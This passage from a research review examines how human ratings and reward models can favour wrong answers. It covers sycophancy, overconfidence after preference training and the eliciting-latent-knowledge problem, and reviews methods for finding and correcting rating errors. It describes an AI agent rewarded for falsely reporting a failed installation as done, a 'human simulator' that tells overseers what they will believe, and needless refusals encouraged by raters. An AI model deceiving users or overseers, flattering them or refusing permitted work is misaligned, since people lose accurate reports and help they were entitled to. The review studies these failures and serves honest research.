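Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they had a language model write 128 answers, half when instructed to support the user and half when instructed to put accuracy first. They then scored all the answers with public reward models trained on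 human comparisons.

The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

The instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the supportive answers could also be more encouraging or assertive, and they didn't control for length. One prompt template also has the user tentatively suggest the correct answer. If those prompts counted towards the 30 to 40%, some of the agreement was correct.

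The researchers next tested whether the sign of the gap predicted how optimising for reward would change agreement. They used a different language model to generate several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one.

This is good evidence that a gap measured on artificial answers predicts what happens when a developer selects among ordinary ones. It doesn't show that raters caused the gap, because the experiment measured reward models, not raters' votes. The researchers also found that a public model trained with RLHF agreed with users' errors more often than the model it started from. That comparison is less informative because they hadn't trained the model themselves on the rewards they measured.

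On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, the average reward favoured correction, and selection made the model more accurate. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful overall but less truthful on some questions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes large gains after RLHF on TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods, although OpenAI hadn't checked whether its RLHF data contained the test questions.

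### Overconfidence after training

The same report contains an early and much-cited example of something training made worse. GPT-4's confidence in its answers to academic multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before further training, but matched much less closely afterwards.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers group answers by the model's confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting larger groups more. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and right on 70% of them, that group has an error of 20 points. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.7 to 7.4 points.

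In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open base models with the assistants built from them, using the same kind of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
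| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Every assistant was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average. The chat format accounted for 2.7 of those points, since the assistants were somewhat better calibrated when given the questions as plain text. Gemma 3 4B's calibration error was about equal to the share of questions it got wrong, as it would be for a model that was certain of every answer.

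These assistants had been trained on example answers as well as preferences, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating them in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. They asked each version every question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The base version and the version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it was significantly miscalibrated. This is the best evidence here that the preference stage itself causes miscalibration, though it comes from a single model.

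Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why the training stages should differ. Initial training penalises a model for giving the actual next word a low probability. A model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time could reduce this penalty by lowering its confidence, so training tends to remove such mismatches. Training on example answers applies the same penalty, but maximising a reward does not.

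The reweighting formula shows how training can instead make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right on 60% of such questions. The reward model doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones, but it scores the more familiar answer 0.23 higher, as in the earlier example of typicality bias. If the most common answer is also the more familiar one, a β of 10 raises its share from 60% to 94%, while the model is still right on 60% of the questions.

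Training can make models overconfident even when raters don't dislike doubt, and it may do so without raters at all. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers also increased overconfidence. The base models in that paper were already overconfident on mathematics, with calibration errors above 30 points. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once and underconfident when they reasoned first, so the result seems to depend on the models and on how researchers measure confidence.

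Benchmark scoring also contributes to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Human voters' tendency to mark down hedged answers is therefore one of several causes of overconfidence, and none of these studies measures how much it contributes.

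### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

So far, the correct answer has lost only because it had a lower reward. More generally, a model trained on labels that are mostly right but sometimes wrong in a predictable way might learn either to report the truth or to predict what the labeller would say.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault to illustrate the problem. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and people judge the results through a camera. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera showed it still in place. The AI predicts what the camera will show, so it must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers want to train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

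People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer, and two different strategies would do well in that training. An honest reporter translates what the AI represents about the vault into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. When people are right, both strategies give the same answer, so training rewards them equally. If a clever plan removes the diamond and fools the camera, the honest reporter says the diamond is gone and the simulator says it is safe.

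An honest reporter and a perfect simulator of the human labellers score equally when every label is right, but wrong labels can give the simulator an advantage. Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions, and people answered 30 wrongly because the camera misled them. The honest reporter matches 970 labels, while the simulator matches all 1,000. The simulator has this advantage only if the errors are systematic, because it couldn't predict random slips.

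The argument doesn't show that real models become simulators. Predicting a person's mistakes may take more machinery than reporting what a model already represents, and if the mistakes are rare, training may never produce the better-scoring strategy. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if there is a plausible way it could fail.

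Correct labels would not remove the problem entirely. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method based only on feedback about a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is right. In one of their examples, a model answers questions about weather reports. Developers can check its answers about temperature against the report, but not its answers about sunshine, which the report doesn't measure. A model that gives its real estimate and one that gives whatever an evaluator would accept can score equally well on everything the developers check. The theorem doesn't show that such training is likely to produce a dishonest model.

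### Raters who see part of what happened

Raters can also reward the wrong behaviour even when they reason correctly, because they may see only part of what a model did. Lang's *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) covers RLHF under this condition, called *partial observability*.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to install a program and sees only its final message. The user knows from experience that 90% of tasks reported as done are done. If the installation fails and the agent admits it, the user rates the result 0. If the agent reports success instead, the user reasonably rates it 0.9, so training on these ratings rewards the agent for hiding the failure.

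It also rewards showing more evidence than the user needs. If the installation works, a short report gets 0.9, while a long log that proves it worked might get 1, even if the user has no other use for the log. In both cases, the user's rating is sensible given what they can see.

Wen and colleagues' reading task had a similar structure, because the reward models had to score arguments without seeing the passage.

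### Which mistakes a model copies

Experiments on *weak-to-strong generalisation* show that a model can sometimes become more accurate than the people or models that taught it, which would be impossible if it simply copied their labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested this by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model given labels only from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them.

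To outperform its teacher, a student has to disagree with it mostly on questions the teacher got wrong. Suppose a teacher mislabels 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A student that copies every label also gets 20 wrong. If the student instead disagrees on 12 questions, and the teacher was wrong on ten of those, the student gets 12 wrong, made up of ten errors it copied and two new ones.

Theoretical work connects the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier results in which the gain appears when the strong student can't fit its weak teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) derives a link between the gain and the expected disagreement under less restrictive assumptions. It finds that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher if it approximates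 an average over possible versions of that teacher. Averaging removes errors that vary between versions, but not errors that all versions share. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* reviews other explanations, in which developers stop training before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors.

Two teachers with the same accuracy can therefore differ in usefulness. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that a teacher's usefulness depends on which of its errors pass to the student. Choosing a teacher by accuracy alone can lead to much worse results than also considering which errors the student picks up.

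The results are encouraging for preference training when raters are careless, but less so when they share a misconception. A large model's training data contains many statements of popular misconceptions, so the model should be able to predict them easily. The errors of a GPT-2-level model may be harder to imitate. If so, experiments that use such a model as the teacher would overstate how well a large model can overcome the mistakes of human teachers.

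In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether predictable errors survive training. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

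The main measure was the probability a model gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

The largest of the four original models, at 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with a consistent false rule (49.3% on problems where the correct and false solutions had the same length). In later runs, models of 418 million to about 3 billion parameters scored between 54.5 and 56.8% with random errors and between 49.3 and 50.7% with a consistent false rule. So the models partly filtered out random errors but treated the consistent falsehood as about equal to the truth.

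When consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, a model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. Consistent errors also survived when Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia text by a fixed scheme, such as writing Japan for France throughout.

The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. The 86-million-parameter model then gave the correct solution 55.6%, which Krestnikov cannot explain. Krestnikov also withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper, including that models filter out complicated false rules more strongly than simple ones. The usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, had exaggerated the preference for truth because random errors spread their probability over many forms.

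These models were tiny by current standards, learned from text rather than votes, and started with no information about the right answers. A reward model starts from a language model that may already represent the truth. But where raters consistently vote against the truth, using that representation would increase the reward model's loss, so training discourages it.

### What a trained model can still recover

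When a model stops giving a correct answer, training may have erased the knowledge behind it or only suppressed the behaviour. In the idealised formula, every answer keeps some probability at any finite β. At a β of 10, the correct answer in the 40–60 example still has a 1.7% share, so a user who asked 40 times would have about an even chance of seeing it at least once. Real training changes weights that a model uses for many purposes, so it can cause damage that the formula leaves out.

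The clearest evidence of suppression is when a model gives the right answer in one context but not another, because its weights are the same in both. Claude 1.3 often answered correctly and then withdrew the answer when a user doubted it. Several recent models contradicted false statements more often when researchers asked about them directly than when a user mentioned them in passing. A different prompt also restores much of the variety lost in creative writing.

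OpenAI found that the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams on average, so preference training had not caused a broad loss of the knowledge these exams test. The average could still hide losses on some questions that were offset by gains on others.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that part of the calibration loss depends on how researchers ask for a model's confidence. They showed models a question with a possible answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models' confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared as their own. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. This narrowed the gap with the base models but didn't close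 it. They changed no weights, so the models must have kept some of the information needed for a better estimate.

Further training can also restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Training it on example answers reduced its calibration error from 16.3 to 3.4 points. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that additional training cut the calibration error of several preference-trained models from 14–20 points to 2–7 points.

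This is weaker evidence of suppression, because a model might learn calibration afresh instead of recovering what it had. The second study also found that once models had been trained too hard for performance, improving their calibration reduced their performance.

The reweighting formula suggests one way that training could lose information about confidence. The reward lead varies from question to question, so training can change which answers look more reliable. Suppose an answer with 60% confidence has a lead of 0.23 and an answer with 90% confidence trails by 0.1. At a β of 10, their probabilities become 94% and 77%, so the less reliable answer now looks more reliable. If training had instead followed a fixed rule, so that every 60% became 94% and every 90% became 99%, a developer could reverse it with a conversion table. No conversion table can restore the order here, so the developer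 would need new labels, or some other trace of the original confidence inside the model.

None of these studies tested erasure directly. To test it, a researcher could choose questions that a model answers correctly, train it on votes that consistently pick wrong answers, and then try to recover the correct ones. If a new prompt recovers them, training only suppressed them. If the model needs as many examples to learn them again as a model that never knew them, training probably erased them.

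## Finding the errors

The most direct way to find rating errors is to use questions with known answers, which are also needed to test whether training has erased a correct answer. Such questions are expensive, so researchers have also developed methods that need less outside evidence, including some that use only the raters' own responses. These cheaper methods generally miss more of the errors that raters share.

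### Test items with known answers

A developer can add to the raters' work some pairs of answers in which the right one is already known, and count how often raters prefer the wrong one. Researchers call these pairs *gold items* or golden questions. *DARC* (2026), which proposes a way to generate answers that takes raters' disagreements into account, describes a typical arrangement. About 10% of the items were checks, split between gold items and simple attention tests. The researchers excluded raters whose verdicts differed too much from the reference verdict on more than 20% of the gold items.

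Measuring an error rate takes more gold items than spotting a careless rater. If raters reject correct answers at a rate p, the 95% margin of error from n independent ratings is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). To estimate a 10% rate to within 3 points, a developer therefore needs

n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384.2

or 385 ratings. Each one must give the rater a chance to reject a correct answer. A pair with one right and one wrong answer always does, but if raters judge single answers and half of those are wrong, the developer needs about 770. If gold items make up 5% of the work, collecting 385 ratings of them takes 7,700 ratings in total.

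The 385 ratings should also come from 385 different items. Having five raters judge 77 items gives the same number of ratings but less information, because raters tend to make errors on the same items. If two raters' errors on an item have a correlation of 0.3, the 385 ratings provide only as much information as about 175 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 4.4 points. The error rate on one kind of answer can also be much higher than the overall rate. Estimating the rates for six kinds separately would take about 2,310 items, and more if some of the rates are closer to 50%. At 50%, the same precision takes 1,068 items for each kind.

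Developers usually choose gold items to catch carelessness. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a careless rater as someone who sometimes picks at random and otherwise follows the ideal preference, so no rater in their model is systematically wrong. They recommend gold items that have very certain answers and look like ordinary work. To find them, they take the pairs where a reward model's predicted chance of one answer winning is furthest from 50%. Among the 10% of pairs with the most extreme predictions, the reward model matched the human choice over 90% of the time on most of the six preference datasets they examined.

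They tried such items on 90 annotators from the recruitment site Prolific. Annotators who got every gold item right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed one. This difference was larger than with a common alternative, an item that tells people to pick a particular option, such as the first.

This way of choosing items makes shared errors harder to find. If most raters prefer a reply that goes along with a user's mistake, the reward model may have low confidence about the pair, which keeps it out of the test. Or the reward model may have learned the mistake, so the pair enters the test with the wrong answer marked as right, and raters who choose the correct answer fail the item. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the candidates, which would catch the mislabelled items but not supply the missing ones. To find systematic errors, developers need independently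 verified items in which the right answer is unwelcome, tentative, strange or hard to check.

With such items, developers can also tell shared errors from random ones by pooling votes. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), researchers compared error rates when using one, three, five or seven judgments per image. Error rates rose with more judgments in the two conditions where the share of images containing the target was most extreme, which indicates shared errors.

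### Second opinions from experts

Gold items measure errors on the items a developer chose to include. To measure errors in the training data, the developer can have experts re-rate a random sample of it. The result is only as accurate as the experts' verdicts.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. To avoid settling disagreements within either pair, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners. On another 14.4%, one pair picked a winner and the other called a tie.

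If the experts were always right, the crowd would have picked the worse reply in at least 9.2% of these comparisons. But the study had no answer key, and the experts' ratings are a poor substitute because experts disagree half the time on the full dataset. The rate may also be higher across the full dataset, because comparisons on which each group agrees internally are probably easier. Expert re-rating is most useful where experts can check something specific, as professional translators did when they compared a translated sentence with the original.

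Rankings of models are not a reliable way to find bad ratings. The experts and the crowd preferred opposite answers in many of MultiPref's individual comparisons, yet they ranked its six models in exactly the same order. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time, so the match is partly due to the small number of models.

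### Pairs that differ in one feature

A developer can find some biases without knowing which answer is right. If two answers with the same content differ only in one feature, such as formatting, a consistent preference for one of them must come from that feature. The hedging tests for LLM judges worked this way. Zhou and colleagues' test of a reward model was a rougher version because it used hedged openings that contained no answers.

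Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model asked to add jargon to an answer might also change other things, such as its grammar or tone. So the researchers had the model rewrite the answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Any general effect of rewriting should then appear in both.

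The test set had 100 constructed pairs of answers per feature, and three people judged each pair. Four reward models and three LLM judges were then tested on the same pairs. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The paper calls this "miscalibration", but it measures disagreement with people, not whether confidence matches accuracy. For the reward models, the conflict exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

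Even a model that always picked the answer most people prefer would sometimes conflict with a majority of three people, because so small a group is a noisy standard. If each person had a 75% chance of picking that answer, the majority would pick it 84% of the time and conflict with the model in the other 16% of cases. This is well below 39.4%, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the result.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, answers with list formatting beat answers without it 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. Under the reward formula, these rates correspond to reward differences of 0.64 and 0.18.

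The jargon result doesn't necessarily mean that raters made mistakes. People favoured jargon less in the controlled pairs than in the training data. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with useful detail, so a rater who rewards the detail also rewards the jargon. A reward model can then learn to favour jargon even without the detail. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people's choices in the controlled pairs and +0.36 for the reward models' choices. The comparison with the training data is only correlational, but it shows how a reward model could acquire a bias that its raters didn't have.

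Because the study uses people's choices as its standard, it can't find a bias that people share with the models. The models chose list formatting 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people least on this feature (about 15%) because people liked lists too. Finding a false-negative error would require a different pair, in which the correct answer lacks the feature and the wrong answer has it. This again requires an answer key, and the researcher has to think of the feature before testing it.

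### Discovering preferences without a hypothesis

Sharma and colleagues' regression likewise started from a list of 23 features. Movva and colleagues let the data supply the list, in three steps.

The method first converts each reply in a pair into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct this difference from 32 numbers, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. Because so few are active at a time, the network tends to use each number for one recurring difference, such as whether a reply contains emojis.

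The second step describes in words what each number measures. For each number, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs in which that number is large, and GPT-5 describes how the two replies differ. To check the description, a smaller model uses it to judge which reply in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the network's numbers.

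They then estimate how each feature affects the vote:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γd))

Here z is the strength of the feature, d is the difference in word count and α is a constant. The weight β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning when length is held fixed. This association doesn't prove that raters chose a reply because of the feature, but a reward model can learn it either way.

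The features seem to capture much of what raters respond to. Some raters in Community Alignment wrote down their reasons, which the method never used. An LLM judge found that 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one feature active in the rated pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The strongest preference in LMArena's votes was against refusals, which lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the researchers found models correctly refusing toxic requests, often losing to a reply with unsafe content. HH-RLHF's raters leaned the other way, and replies that engaged with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower. A developer who combined the two datasets would be training on contradictory votes.

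To test whether the Arena votes did any harm, Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of those with the strongest anti-refusal feature and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper reports as 37%. Random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly. Reversing votes also moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on Arena's rating scale, so in this case bad votes distorted a ranking.

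This is strong evidence that the method found votes that made the reward model less safe. But the model still failed more than half of the safety questions. The researchers selected votes by the strength of the feature rather than reviewing each one, so they may have reversed some votes against needless refusals. The rise in safety accuracy doesn't by itself show whether the reward model also came to score needless refusals too highly.

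The method finds preferences, but someone still has to decide which are mistaken. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest this was because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters were politically in the centre or on the left. The raters were probably right, but a reward model could learn from their ratings to penalise the subject even where it matters.

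The network may also fail to detect some errors because its only input is the replies. It can detect that one reply agrees more with the user, but may not be able to determine whether the user was right. It also can't measure a preference for a feature that never varies between the replies.

### A committee of reward models

Another approach is to compare each vote with the scores of models trained on other data. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) did this for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, counting how many of eight top-performing public reward models scored the rater's chosen reply higher. The last column of the table is a baseline calculated as if each of the eight models chose at random.

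| Reward models that agreed with the rater | Share of votes | Share if the models guessed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% | 35.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% | 63.3% |
| All 8 | 37.1% | 0.4% |

The first two rows make up the "over 25%" of the dataset that Yeh and colleagues describe as having low or no agreement. The baseline shows that these two rows should be treated differently from each other. Agreement from one to three models is common when the models choose at random, so it may mean only that the replies were about equally good, whereas unanimous disagreement would rarely happen by chance.

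Yeh and colleagues had three annotators re-rate 40 pairs from each row, with extra options to mark both replies as good or both as bad. Among the unanimously rejected votes that the annotators also opposed, 64% were clear mistakes. In one pair, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the original rater chose a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and some toys.

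Even if 64% of all the unanimously rejected votes were clear mistakes, those mistakes would make up only about 4.6% of the dataset. The other problems included matters of taste and pairs where both replies were harmful or irrelevant. The 25% figure is therefore best read as the share of votes worth rechecking, not as an error rate.

A committee works well when its members make different mistakes. If eight models each err independently on 20% of pairs, all eight will be wrong on about one pair in 390,000. But if they all learned from similar votes to mark down corrections, they will all be wrong whenever that bias decides the outcome. All eight will then agree with a mistaken vote against a correction, which makes it look as reliable as a vote can. If the developer automatically reverses votes that all eight models reject, the clean-up will also turn a correct vote for the correction into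 an error.

There is some evidence that models share such leanings. Jha tested three LLM judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Google, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha suggested that the judges' training data may have come mostly from crowdworkers, but could not test this.

To measure what a committee misses, a developer has to re-rate votes that the committee supports. Yeh and colleagues rechecked 40 such votes, which is too few. Even if annotators find no mistakes in 40 votes, the true error rate could be as high as 7%.

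### Raters who contradict themselves

Consistency checks don't require a second rater, because they compare scores given by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of the pairs they examined in PRISM were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of those in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are.

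One PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring the alarms, but gave a 0 to a differently worded request for a plan to do much the same thing. Carelessness does not fully explain such cases, since annotators who passed attention checks also rated inconsistently.

The same PluriHarms data produced the earlier finding that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

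A consistent error passes these checks. Suppose a rater judges the same pair twice and has a chance p of picking the wrong answer each time. The chance of giving the same verdict both times is

p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who is wrong 10% of the time is consistent 82% of the time, as is a rater who is wrong 90% of the time, and a rater who is always wrong is perfectly consistent. A consistency filter could therefore remove someone who makes random mistakes on 30% of pairs but keep someone who is certain that switching doors makes no difference in the Monty Hall problem. The filtered data would contain less noise, but systematic errors could make up a larger share of it.

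Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will give stable answers even if the developer meant something else. They suggest interviewing raters or testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

Consistency checks can still catch a systematic error if the developer varies whatever triggers it between showings. For example, a rater who accepts a plainly worded answer and later rejects a hedged version of it has revealed a bias against hedges. Showing the rater the same wording twice would not have revealed that bias.

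### Answers that are more popular than people predict

If most raters make the same mistake, a majority vote selects the wrong answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) showed that asking a second question can sometimes recover the right answer. Each person answers the original question and then predicts how other people will answer it. The method selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

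Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes, probably because Philadelphia is large and historically important. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know these two rates but not which situation they are in, and at first they consider both equally likely.

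Someone inclined to say yes takes that inclination as evidence that Philadelphia is the capital, because it is more common if Philadelphia is. Their estimate of the chance that it is rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, so they expect 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes. The same reasoning gives the figures for someone inclined to say no.

| Vote | Share of people | Chance they give that Philadelphia is the capital | Share of "yes" votes they predict |
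|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 60% | 78% |
| No | 40% | 20% | 66% |

The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2% for yes, which leaves 26.8% for no. The actual split is 60% yes and 40% no. "No" is more common than predicted, so the method selects it, which is correct even though the majority said yes.

The method works in this model because everyone's prediction blends two situations, the real one and one in which fewer people choose the right answer. These predictions therefore underestimate support for the right answer.

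Asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, to which the right answer is yes. In their example, two-thirds of people say yes to each question, and on both questions the yes voters are 67% confident and the no voters 83%. No formula based on votes and confidence could distinguish the questions. But the average predicted share of yes votes is 81% for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia, so yes is surprisingly unpopular for Philadelphia and surprisingly popular for Columbia.

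In a test on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but 14% on general knowledge.

The artworks show how the surprisingly popular method can correct an error that voting makes worse. Art professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The method needed only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as expensive, which removed the bias towards low prices.

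These gains may not carry over to ordinary preference data. The state-capital questions always named the state's most populous city, which is a tempting wrong answer whenever the capital is another city. The researchers also chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority in a pilot study was wrong on about half of them. The method can improve on a majority vote only where the majority is wrong, and the majority is probably right on most ordinary comparisons.

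The method also depends on people being able to predict one another. The general-knowledge study was the only one that used Mechanical Turk workers, and for 81% of its questions the average prediction was between 40% and 60%. In the other studies, this was true of 22% of items. Predictions near 50% bring the result closer to a simple majority vote, which may be why the gain was so small. This is discouraging for preference training, since many raters are crowdworkers too.

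The Monty Hall problem can illustrate a worse failure. Suppose 13% of raters say that switching is better. They expect 15% of people to agree, and the other 87% of raters expect only 5% to favour switching. The average prediction is about 6%, so "switch" is surprisingly popular at 13% and the method correctly selects it. But if the 87% expected 20% of people to favour switching, perhaps because they had heard that the puzzle was controversial, the average prediction would be about 19% and the method would select the wrong answer.

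The method also can't supply knowledge that the group lacks. If the evidence available to people is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be false. People can manipulate the result by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honest predictions. Raters would have to say which reply is correct, not which they prefer, because a surprisingly popular preference isn't necessarily a correct answer.

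The method is also expensive, because it needs a group of people to vote and make predictions about every pair, while preference datasets often have only one vote per pair. A developer could use it only on a sample of suspicious pairs, such as those that several reward models rank differently.

Replacing the people with language models would be cheaper, but *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the surprisingly popular method did no better than majority voting when the voters were models. The method is also harder to apply to rankings than to pairs. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that applying the original method directly to a ranking would require people to predict the share of votes for every possible order. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each person would have to make between 24 and 362,880 predictions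 per set of answers.

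## Correcting the errors

Once developers know which correct answers raters tend to reject, they can change how people rate, adjust the reward that a model learns from the ratings, or stop relying on ratings for that kind of question. Any of these corrections can go too far. For example, a model trained too hard against agreeing with users will contradict users who are right.

### Independent raters

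When the person who wrote a message also rates the replies, any mistake in the message is the rater's own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on these ratings makes models more sycophantic than training on ratings from independent people, because raters favour replies that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested this.

If they are right, independent raters should help with uncommon mistakes but do little about common ones. Suppose people who hold a false belief pick the correction 30% of the time, and everyone else picks it 80% of the time. If the people who wrote the messages do the rating, corrections win 30% of comparisons. With independent raters, one in five of whom shares the belief, corrections win 70%. But if 87% of the independent raters share it, corrections win only about 37%.

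Independent raters may also favour agreement because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a rater can prefer the more supportive reply without sharing the user's belief. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred affirming replies even when the conflict came from somebody else's life. Independent raters also know less about what the user wanted, which matters little when they rate an answer about a boiling point but a lot when they rate a letter to the user's sister.

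### Sources, policies and critiques

A rater who can't tell which answer is right may do better with a reliable source. In one study, people with a reference answer judged hedged answers about as accurately as plain ones. In another, professional translators working from the original text recognised good translations that crowd workers had marked down. Neither study compared the same raters with and without the source, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Raters also need time to use a source. Wen and colleagues' readers could consult the passage, but with only three minutes each they misjudged about 41% of the original model's answers.

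A written policy is more useful when the rater understands an answer but dislikes it. It can require raters to rate a refusal above a threatening letter, even when the user wanted the letter. But if the developer makes a mistake in the policy, every rater who follows it repeats the mistake. Bai and colleagues' rule for harmlessness, for example, probably led raters to reward some needless refusals.

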